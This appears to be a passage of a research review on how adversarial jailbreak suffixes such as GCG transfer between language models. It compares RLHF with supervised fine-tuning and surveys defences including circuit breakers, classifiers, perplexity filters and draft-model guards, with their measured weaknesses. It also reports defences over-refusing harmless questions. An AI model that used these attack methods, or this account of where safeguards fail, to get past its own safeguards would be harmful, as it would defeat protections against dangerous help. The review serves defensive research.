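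For one suffix to weaken refusals in two models, both must have a refusal signal that the suffix can affect. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides some evidence that such signals correspond, even though separately trained models use different internal coordinates. The study translated one model's refusal direction into another model's coordinates and erased it there. In three pairs of models, this raised the attack success rate about as much as erasing the second model's own refusal direction. In one test, from Mamba (a model built without attention) to Mistral, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% when the researchers erased a random direction. The translation required access to both models, which a transferred suffix attack lacks, so the result shows that the models have a similar weak point but not that a given suffix will exploit it.

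Training may affect how exposed that weak point is. *AnchorRep* reports that reusing a suffix on new requests worked far better on some models than on others. It suggests that universal suffixes are a sign of insufficient safety training rather than an unavoidable result of how these models represent text.

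## Does RLHF resist transferred attacks better than supervised fine-tuning?

In the main study of this question, Meade and colleagues found in 2024 that GCG suffixes almost never transferred to open models trained with RLHF or DPO, while models fine-tuned only to imitate example refusals were much easier to attack. But the models also differed in many ways besides their training method. Later comparisons that controlled for more of these differences gave mixed results, and attacks have transferred to commercial models trained with RLHF.

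### Transfer to models trained with RLHF or DPO

Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Developers had trained six of them for safety with RLHF or DPO: two sizes each of Llama-2-Chat and Gemma, and two versions of Starling-7B. The other seven, which included Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had no such training.

The researchers began with three sets of proxies from Zou and colleagues' work: the smaller Vicuna alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They made three suffixes on each set, using 25 AdvBench requests, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. They then tested the suffixes on other models with the same 25 requests. Because the requests stayed the same, a failure is stronger evidence that a suffix did not transfer to the new model.

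The mean rise over the no-attack rate was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. The researchers recorded any fall as zero, so falls could not offset rises, and no suffix can have raised the rate on any of them.

Results on the models without preference optimisation were mixed. Suffixes from two of the three proxy sets transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes made on Vicuna alone transferred to Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the attacks, although it had no safety training with RLHF or DPO.

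To check whether Vicuna was simply a poor proxy for models trained with RLHF, Meade and colleagues made suffixes on each of the six preference-trained models and on three pairs from the same family. These did not transfer reliably either. Suffixes made on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues later found nearly the same result, with a 1.4% success rate from the smaller model to the larger.

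Even direct attacks often failed. Suffixes optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat itself raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4.0 points. Two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers, so the third must have raised the rate by 12 points, or three requests out of 25.

Some of these failures are more informative than others. The suffixes made on Vicuna worked on Vicuna, so their failure on Llama 2 is good evidence that Llama 2 resisted them. When a suffix barely works on its own proxy, its failure on another model is weaker evidence of resistance. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that many of their searches on preference-trained models reached the time limit without finding anything useful.

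### Why two sizes of one model may not share a suffix

A suffix can fail on a model from the same family, even though the developer is the same and the training is similar. One likely reason is that the two sizes of Llama 2 come from separate pre-training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives a measure of how much separate pre-training matters, because its 150 models all had the same safety training.

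Across about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, the rates at which two models failed to refuse had a correlation of 0.984 if the models shared a pre-training run and 0.811 if they came from separate runs on the same data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run and 27% of pairs from separate runs.

A correlation of 0.811 is high, so separate pre-training explains some loss of transfer but not a fall to zero. However, that study used ready-made jailbreaks. A suffix that a search program has fitted to one model's weights may depend more on the details of that model's training run.

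### Models that learned to refuse by imitation

Meade and colleagues then studied models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone. Two of these, Vicuna and Koala, were trained on the answers of larger chatbots. The researchers trained three more from the base version of Llama2-7B. They trained Saferpaca on general instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, and SelfAlign on answers that a base model had written under a short list of human guidelines. They trained the third to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to ordinary conversations.

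Most of these models looked safe when given harmful requests with no suffix attached. The table gives the share of these requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | AdvBench | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimisation | 0% | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimisation | 0% | 1.0% |
| Copy of Llama2-7B-Chat | Imitation of that model | 0% | 0.2% |
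| Saferpaca-7B | 2,000 safety examples | 4% | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Answers written under guidelines | 0% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Imitation of a larger chatbot | 8% | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Imitation of a larger chatbot | 32% | 20.4% |

The difference was much larger with suffixes. When the researchers ran GCG directly on Vicuna, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and the copy, success rates rose sharply within the first few steps of the search. On Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the search was slower, and the suffixes it found worked less often and less consistently.

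The researchers also tried suffixes from 21 sets of proxies and picked the set whose suffixes transferred best to each target. Even then, almost none transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, while many transferred to Koala and Saferpaca.

The copy refused plain requests almost as reliably as Llama 2 and started from the same base model, but suffixes optimised on it succeeded far more easily. This is probably because the copy learned only from Llama 2's answers to ordinary conversations, which included no examples of how Llama 2 replies to a request followed by gibberish.

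Suffixes made on the imitating models also worked on requests that were not used to find them. All four models with detailed results in the study were more vulnerable on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. The suffixes worked almost as well on test sets about hate speech, controversial topics and malicious intentions such as fraud. They did worse on a fifth set, but part of the drop may come from the test itself, which includes at least one harmless question (which country the Dutch live in).

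Meade and colleagues warn developers who test a model only with plain harmful requests against concluding that a few thousand example refusals have made it as safe as Llama 2.

### Agreement with the 2023 results

Direct attacks on Llama 2 mostly failed in the study by Meade and colleagues, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported an 84% success rate for a universal suffix optimised directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the two studies used different tests. Meade and colleagues chose a more varied set of requests, judged responses with Llama Guard instead of a list of refusal phrases, and averaged over three suffixes. Their figure of 4.0 points is also for the larger Llama 2.

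They then repeated the 2023 test on the smaller model with the phrase list and randomly chosen AdvBench requests.

| Universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Requests used in the search | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 88% | 84% |
| Meade and colleagues, best of three suffixes | 84.6% | 59.7% |
| Meade and colleagues, average of three suffixes | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The best suffix came close to the original result on the requests used in the search. The average across the three suffixes was far lower, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Results evidently vary widely between searches on Llama 2, so one group can report 84% and another a much lower figure without either having made a mistake.

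Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, a model trained with RLHF, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that in most runs GCG does not find a suffix that transfers to a preference-trained model, and that the suffixes it does find do not work on most other models. They do not claim that such transfer is impossible. Their position is compatible with the description of transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* as "empirically well-established", since a real effect can be unreliable.

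### Is RLHF the cause?

Llama 2, Gemma and Starling were harder to attack than Vicuna, Koala and the other models in the comparison. This doesn't establish that RLHF was the reason, because the models also came from different developers, who used different safety data and put in different amounts of work. Models trained with RLHF may also have had supervised fine-tuning first.

Differences in pre-training could account for some of the gap. The 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* all had the same safety training, but some complied with jailbreaks more often than others. The choice of pre-training data explained an estimated 49% of this variation, with a wide margin of error. A comparison between Gemma and Koala mixes the effect of pre-training data with the effect of RLHF.

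The three models that Meade and colleagues trained themselves avoid this problem, because they share a base model with Llama2-7B-Chat, and they provide the best evidence in the study. But the comparison is still between a commercial developer's whole safety programme and a modest amount of extra training by a university team. If Meta had put the same effort into writing example refusals, including refusals of requests with suffixes attached, supervised fine-tuning might have done much better.

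The system prompts differed too. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat had one with instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while the one for Vicuna and Guanaco only called for helpful, detailed and polite answers. This may help explain why OpenChat resisted the attacks without preference optimisation. It can't be the full explanation, because Gemma resisted without a system prompt, and the copy of Llama 2 was vulnerable despite being trained with Llama 2's own system prompt.

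Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on how developers' effort affects robustness. They fine-tuned older models on material from a public jailbreak benchmark to test whether newer models were robust only because they had seen such material in training. This cut attack success by an average of 27.9% on the benchmark and 26.1% on new requests chosen to have little overlap with it, but the latest models were still far more robust. The researchers credit better data, several stages of safety training, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. Large developers usually combine all of these with RLHF, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributes.

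A fair test would train the same base model on the same harmful requests, with the same number of examples, and vary only whether the model imitates good answers or learns from comparisons between answers. It would measure resistance to both transferred suffixes and direct attacks. The studies comparing the two methods published in 2025 and 2026 each meet some of these conditions.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

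The broadest of these studies suggests that models with supervised fine-tuning alone resist attacks better. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 open models of up to five billion parameters against 12 attacks, including GCG. Some of the models were available both with supervised fine-tuning alone and with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. In most cases, the version without DPO was 10 to 40% more robust.

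The added DPO was general-purpose training, not safety training, which probably explains the result. When people prefer the more helpful of two answers, DPO teaches a model to be helpful and may weaken refusals it learned earlier. So preference optimisation does not protect a model by itself, and much depends on the preferences in the data. Wang and colleagues also found that vulnerability depended more on the details of training than on model size. For GCG and the other suffix attacks, the researchers optimised each suffix on the target model, so these results do not measure transfer.

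*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares supervised safety training with DPO on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using examples of several jailbreak methods to teach the model to refuse. With DPO alone, resistance to PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, rose and fell as the number of examples grew. Supervised training gave steadier results. But the starting model was a finished chat model that already had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare when used to create that training in the first place.

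Other results favour preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO gave the lowest success rates for two hand-written jailbreaks. The paper compared DPO mostly with methods that adjust a model's activations while it runs, so this does not show that DPO beats supervised fine-tuning. DPO's protection also weakened the most after further training on harmless data, with the average success rate of the two attacks rising by 27 percentage points.

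*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than supervised fine-tuning did on three safety datasets, and safer than a preference-based method did. On one broad benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored best in nearly all categories of harm. This is useful evidence about refusals in general, but the copy of Llama 2 also refused harmful requests well and still complied when suffixes were added.

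Some of the largest differences are between two forms of supervised fine-tuning that use different kinds of training examples. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. These models resisted GCG and attacks that supply the opening of the reply better than models given ordinary supervised training on jailbreak examples. Against PAIR, the ordinary training barely improved on the base model. Adding reinforcement learning produced the highest safety score.

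This fits the evidence that ordinary safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compared standard supervised fine-tuning with a method designed to make a model adopt a safe role instead of memorising refusals. Against attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer, the new method held the attack success rate to 23.3% on Gemma2-2B and 16.5% on Llama3.1-8B, less than half the rates after standard training. Qi and colleagues likewise made GCG less effective by training on interrupted harmful answers.

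None of these comparisons repeats the 2024 test of transferred suffixes while changing only the training method. Together, though, they make it unlikely that RLHF or DPO is reliably better than supervised fine-tuning regardless of the training data. More plausibly, Llama 2 resisted the transferred suffixes because Meta's training covered more kinds of input, and preference optimisation was one way to achieve that coverage.

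### RLHF in commercial models

Successful attacks on commercial models also show that RLHF does not make a model immune. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been through RLHF when Zou and colleagues attacked them, and the best IRIS prompt later succeeded on most requests to GPT-4o. That prompt began as hand-written text, so its success does not contradict the finding that bare GCG suffixes rarely transfer to preference-trained models. Bare suffixes almost always failed in the same tests on GPT-4o.

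Llama 2's resistance to GCG may also be partly due to the limits of GCG's search, since Liao and Sun's suffix-writing model broke the 7-billion-parameter version on nearly every request when given enough attempts.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove from four premises, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that however rare training makes a bad behaviour, some prompt can bring it back unless the training removes it entirely.

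1. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's average score measures how well it behaves.

2. The model's output is a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $P_-$ is the bad component, and $\alpha$ is its share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make $\alpha$ tiny, but the premise is that $\alpha$ stays above zero.

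3. The bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Its average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.

4. The two components remain distinguishable. A sentence written by the bad component is, on average, more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale. This has to hold however much text has come before.

The proof works much as a detective does when weighing evidence between two suspects. A prompt $s$ changes the odds on which component is producing the text:

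$$\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad component, each one multiplies the odds by about $e^{\beta}$ or more. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1% and $\beta$ is 2, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The bad component's weight is then about 75% after four sentences and over 99% after six, and the model continues as the bad component would.

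The theorem turns this into a limit on the length of the prompt. For any small number $\epsilon$, some prompt with a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. With the same invented numbers and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 5.3, or six whole sentences.

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer, which is bad for defenders. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer, with $\alpha$ at one in a million, adds only about 3.5 sentences to the prompt. If $\alpha$ were exactly zero, no prompt could raise the odds above zero, so the theorem treats rare behaviour differently from behaviour that has been removed.

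Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective system prompt. An attacker then needs a longer prompt, but the extra length grows only in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

### Could RLHF make bad behaviour easier to recall?

The theorem applies equally to supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, since either can leave a small $\alpha$ behind. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, because a model that has learned to separate good behaviour from bad may treat each bad sentence as stronger evidence.

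The two effects work against each other. The components reach roughly equal weight after $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences. If a model has $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.4$ before RLHF, this takes 5.8 sentences. If RLHF changes the values to $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=2$, the behaviour becomes a hundred times rarer, but the components reach roughly equal weight after only 3.5 sentences.

The evidence comes from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of it to behave badly and used the copy's text as a stand-in for the bad component. The chat model began to follow the bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training.

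These experiments concerned disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, not requests for dangerous help, and what makes a model adopt an attitude from earlier text may differ from what makes it refuse a request. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open. The suffix results don't support it, since the preference-trained models were harder to attack, but a gibberish suffix is a very different prompt from several sentences of bad behaviour.

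### Existence is not transfer

The theorem's premises are open to question. A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so a small amount of bad behaviour nearly always remains, but this remainder may not act as a separate component that behaves badly after every prompt. A model trained to break off harmful answers produces some text that starts badly and ends in a refusal. A bad sentence in its output is therefore weaker evidence that more will follow, so $\beta$ may shrink as the text goes on. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and the model could still recover after that.

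Even if every premise holds, the theorem shows that a prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component. An attacker with access to that component could easily find a working prompt, and Wolf and colleagues prove that, with one further assumption, most long enough samples would work. But they note that nobody has such access in real applications. They approximated the component with a retrained copy of the target, which an attacker cannot make without the target's weights.

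Transfer needs something more, because the attacker would have to draw the sentences from a proxy. Write $Q_-$ for the proxy's bad component. The average evidence that one of its sentences gives about the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q_-}\left[\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}\right],$$

and none of the four premises keeps this above zero. If the proxy's sentences are typically twice as likely under the target's good component as under its bad one, each sentence halves the odds of bad behaviour, and a longer prompt makes the attack less likely to work. The theorem is therefore consistent with both of the observed outcomes. A prompt that breaks Llama2-13B-Chat can exist even though none of the suffixes made on Llama2-7B-Chat reliably did so.

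## What do other defences add?

A transfer attack succeeds only if every step works. The attacker needs a suitable proxy, and the finished prompt has to reach the target. The target then has to begin complying and go on to give a harmful answer, which has to reach the attacker. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF mostly affect whether the target begins to comply. Other defences act at other steps, and a company can combine several.

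Most published tests of these defences use direct attacks, in which the attacker optimises the prompt on the defended model. A model that resists direct attacks will usually resist transferred prompts too, but a low success rate can also mean the attacker's search was too weak.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training generates attacks against a model during training and trains it to refuse them. A fixed collection of suffixes isn't enough, because the model's weaknesses change as its weights change. But running a full GCG search for every training example would be very slow, since each prompt takes about 20 minutes on a model with seven billion weights.

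*HarmBench* introduced a compromise called R2D2. The researchers kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, updated a few of them against the current model before each training step, and regularly restarted a fifth of the pool for variety. Let $q$ be the probability of an affirmative opening after an adversarial prompt, and $r$ the probability of a fixed refusal. Training then tries to reduce

$$L = -\log(1-q) - \log r + L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

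The first term directly opposes the attacker's search. It is 2.30 when the affirmative opening has probability 0.9, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The last term is the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which helps keep the model useful.

Direct GCG attacks succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with about 30% for the Llama 2 chat models. The researchers also averaged the success rates of three versions of GCG, one of which reused suffixes made on other models. That average was about a quarter of the average for the next most robust model.

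R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR's rewritten prompts. The researchers concluded that broad protection may require training on several kinds of attack. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability out of ten, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the defence.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that doesn't involve training on particular attacks. They trained models so that their internal activations change when they start to produce a harmful answer. Even if a transferred suffix gets the model to say "Sure", it should then be unable to continue usefully, whereas ordinary safety training gives little protection at that point.

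The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Both read the same text, and $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are their activations. Training reduces one loss on harmful answers and another on ordinary conversations:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\rVert.$$

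The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original model represents part of a harmful answer as $(1,0)$. If the new model represents it as $(0.8,0.6)$, the loss is 0.8. If the new model represents it as $(0,1)$, the loss is 0, and its activations no longer resemble those the original model used to write the answer. On ordinary text, the second loss keeps the new model's activations close to the original's.

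The researchers often left the harmful request out of the training text and kept only the answer. This taught the model to react to the harmful content itself, however the attacker had obtained it.

They compared the method with R2D2 on versions of Mistral-7B. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Ordinary model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
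| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack used to train it, and much worse against the others. Of these attacks, TAP-Transfer is the most relevant here because it reuses prompts that a language model wrote for a different target.

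On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of direct GCG from 44.5% to 2.5% and hardly changed the model's scores on standard tests. But the model also refused 6.2% of harmless messages in a sample of real conversations, up from 2.2%.

The 2.5% success rate partly reflected GCG's limits. Huang and colleagues later achieved 25% against circuit breakers with a universal attack, which is still well below the 44.5% that GCG achieved without the defence but ten times the rate in the original test.

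Zou, Phan and colleagues also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at each token of its reply and stop the reply if they detect harm. With a probe on Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 9.1% or 11.6% of requests, depending on the type of probe. The attack was not designed to evade the probe, so this is a weak test against a fully informed attacker but a more realistic test of transfer, where an attacker working on a proxy has no access to the target's probe.

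### Reasoning about safety rules

Developers can also train a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Because the model works through the request before writing the first words of its reply, it has a chance to recognise the harm despite the suffix.

Such training improved resistance to GCG in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, but long reasoning alone doesn't protect a model. Huang and colleagues' best prompt succeeded on 48% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 90% of those to DeepSeek's reasoning model, and 76% of those to GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. Different safety training is a likely reason for the gap between the two reasoning models, although OpenAI also appeared to filter prompts to its o1 models.

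The main drawback is that the model has to generate extra text for each request, but the company can monitor that text too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that hidden reasoning may show that a model is about to comply even when the final answer is in code or another language.

### Filters for unnatural text

A GCG suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a company can try to block it before it reaches the target. The standard filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text:

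$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of the prompt. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.001. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* compared a perplexity filter with guards based on language models. The filter missed the fewest attacks in some cases, but because harmless text can also be unusual, it blocked 12% of harmless prompts, compared with about 2% for the other guards.

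Other tests suggest that filters block fewer harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two filters that examine only the surface of the text. Neither blocked any of a matched set of 100 harmless prompts. The number of harmless prompts a filter blocks depends on its threshold and on what people send.

The larger problem is that a jailbreak can be readable text, as the prompts that transferred best to GPT-4o were. A perplexity filter is most effective against gibberish prompts, which already transfer worst to such models.

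### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A company can also use separate models to check each user's message and the target's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented system, which Anthropic designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each kind. The researchers then translated and reworded these examples, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

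One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as the model writes it, estimating at every token the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after three successive tokens are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.71, the software stops the reply at the third token.

The classifiers add two obstacles that the proxy doesn't have. The probability that a transferred prompt succeeds becomes

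$$P(\text{message passes}) \times P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{reply passes}),$$

where each probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded. Suppose a prompt makes the target comply half the time, but only 20% of such messages and 10% of the resulting replies get past the classifiers. The overall success rate is then 1%. A search on the proxy can improve the middle probability, but it gives the attacker no information about the other two.

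The classifier on replies is especially useful against GCG because a gibberish suffix may get the model to answer but doesn't disguise the answer. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks this classifier counters.

In a test of an early version of the classifier, 405 people were invited to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nobody got more than six answers with similar detail to the unprotected model's. One apparent success resulted from a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

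The early version also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. These figures are encouraging, but human testers spent their thousands of hours testing the early version, not the improved one.

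*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that judges each reply together with the conversation before it. This makes it harder to hide harmful content in a reply that looks innocent on its own. To save money, the system runs its more expensive classifiers only on content that a cheaper check has flagged.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that an attacker can defeat such classifiers too, but only with several hundred thousand queries. A provider can watch for that volume of queries as a sign of an attack.

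Several layers of defence help less if they fail on the same prompts. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Companies often build classifiers from language models, so the similarities that let a jailbreak transfer from a proxy to a target might also let one prompt mislead both the target and its classifier.

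Refusals of harmless requests can also accumulate as defences are added, and tests with ordinary prompts can miss them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a guard model and a probe each raised the share of harmless prompts left unanswered from 8% to 26%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December 2026 that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

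### A guard that uses transfer

If jailbreaks transfer between models, a company can test each incoming prompt on a small model before sending it to a large one. Hongyu Cai and colleagues built such a guard in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A small model drafts several replies to the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 reads the prompt with each draft and labels the draft safe or unsafe. The large model receives the prompt only if few enough drafts are labelled unsafe.

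A guard that reads only the prompt can miss a disguised request. The small model's drafts show what the prompt may lead a model to write, and their poor quality doesn't matter because only the guard reads them. One of the small models had 125 million weights, while two of the three large models had at least 70 billion.

The jailbreak doesn't have to transfer reliably for this to work. In the main tests, the guard used 20 drafts and blocked the prompt if more than 15% were unsafe, so four unsafe drafts were enough. Suppose a jailbreak makes each draft unsafe with a probability of 0.3. If the drafts are independent, the chance of at least four unsafe ones is

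$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{20-k} \approx 89\%.$$

For a harmless prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe draft, the same calculation gives less than 0.01%. In practice, drafts for the same prompt resemble each other, so the guard won't separate the two cases this cleanly. But Cai and colleagues found that ordinary prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts, while jailbreaks often produced some.

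The best version of the guard missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.74% for AutoDAN, which produces more readable prompts. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

The new guard also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's finished replies, though the difference varied so much that the new guard can't have been better in every case. Its clearest advantage was speed, since it rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's reply took up to 334 seconds.

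This experiment optimised the attacks on the large models and then tried them on small ones, the opposite of the usual transfer attack. It didn't test prompts made on a small open proxy, which might affect a small draft model even more strongly. The harmless prompts were ordinary questions and tasks, so the 98% figure doesn't show how the guard would treat harmless questions that look dangerous.

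### How well commercial safeguards hold

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard tests complete commercial systems, including any filters their developers have added. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues used the same jailbreaks to ask four leading models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

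| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they are minimum estimates, because nobody knows whether this method would ever find a universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of random combinations worked on a model, 1,000 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, warns that finding no universal jailbreak in this test does not certify a model as secure.

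The leaderboard doesn't directly measure transfer from open proxies. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that searches for a prompt step by step. However, they fixed each jailbreak in advance and did not adapt it to the target, like an attacker who reuses a finished prompt from a proxy. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused reliably under those conditions, so highly capable models can have low transfer rates, at least for the dangers that developers guard against most carefully.

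Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such systems publicly, but the test treated each product as a whole, so it can't show how much any one layer contributed. When checked against human labels, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted only 2.3% of failed ones as successes, so the counts of successful attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more likely to be too low than too high.

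The AI security company Gray Swan has since tested newer models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Gray Swan and FAR.AI used different attacks and measures, so the 5.7% doesn't show how much Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

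Safeguards have become stronger over the longer term. According to Computer Weekly, AISI reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Limits on distillation and open release

The remaining option is to make good proxies harder to get. Angell and colleagues showed that training one model on another's answers can make jailbreaks transfer better between them. A company could therefore limit how many answers each customer collects, hide its models' reasoning, or look for accounts that seem to be gathering training data.

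Such limits would be hard to enforce without affecting legitimate customers, because many businesses send large numbers of harmless requests for ordinary reasons. Blocking only harmful requests wouldn't be enough, since imitating answers to harmless ones can also improve transfer.

The limits would not end transfer either, since the 2023 suffixes also worked on PaLM-2, which none of their proxies had imitated.

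OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some models and sell access to others. If a company's open and closed models share data or training methods, the open model could be an unusually good proxy for attacking the closed one.

Related models can share weaknesses. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But V4-Pro's safeguards failed against nearly every attack in the test, so the jailbreak's success may be due more to weak safeguards than to the models' shared origins. Suffixes rarely transferred between the two sizes of Llama 2, even though they are related.

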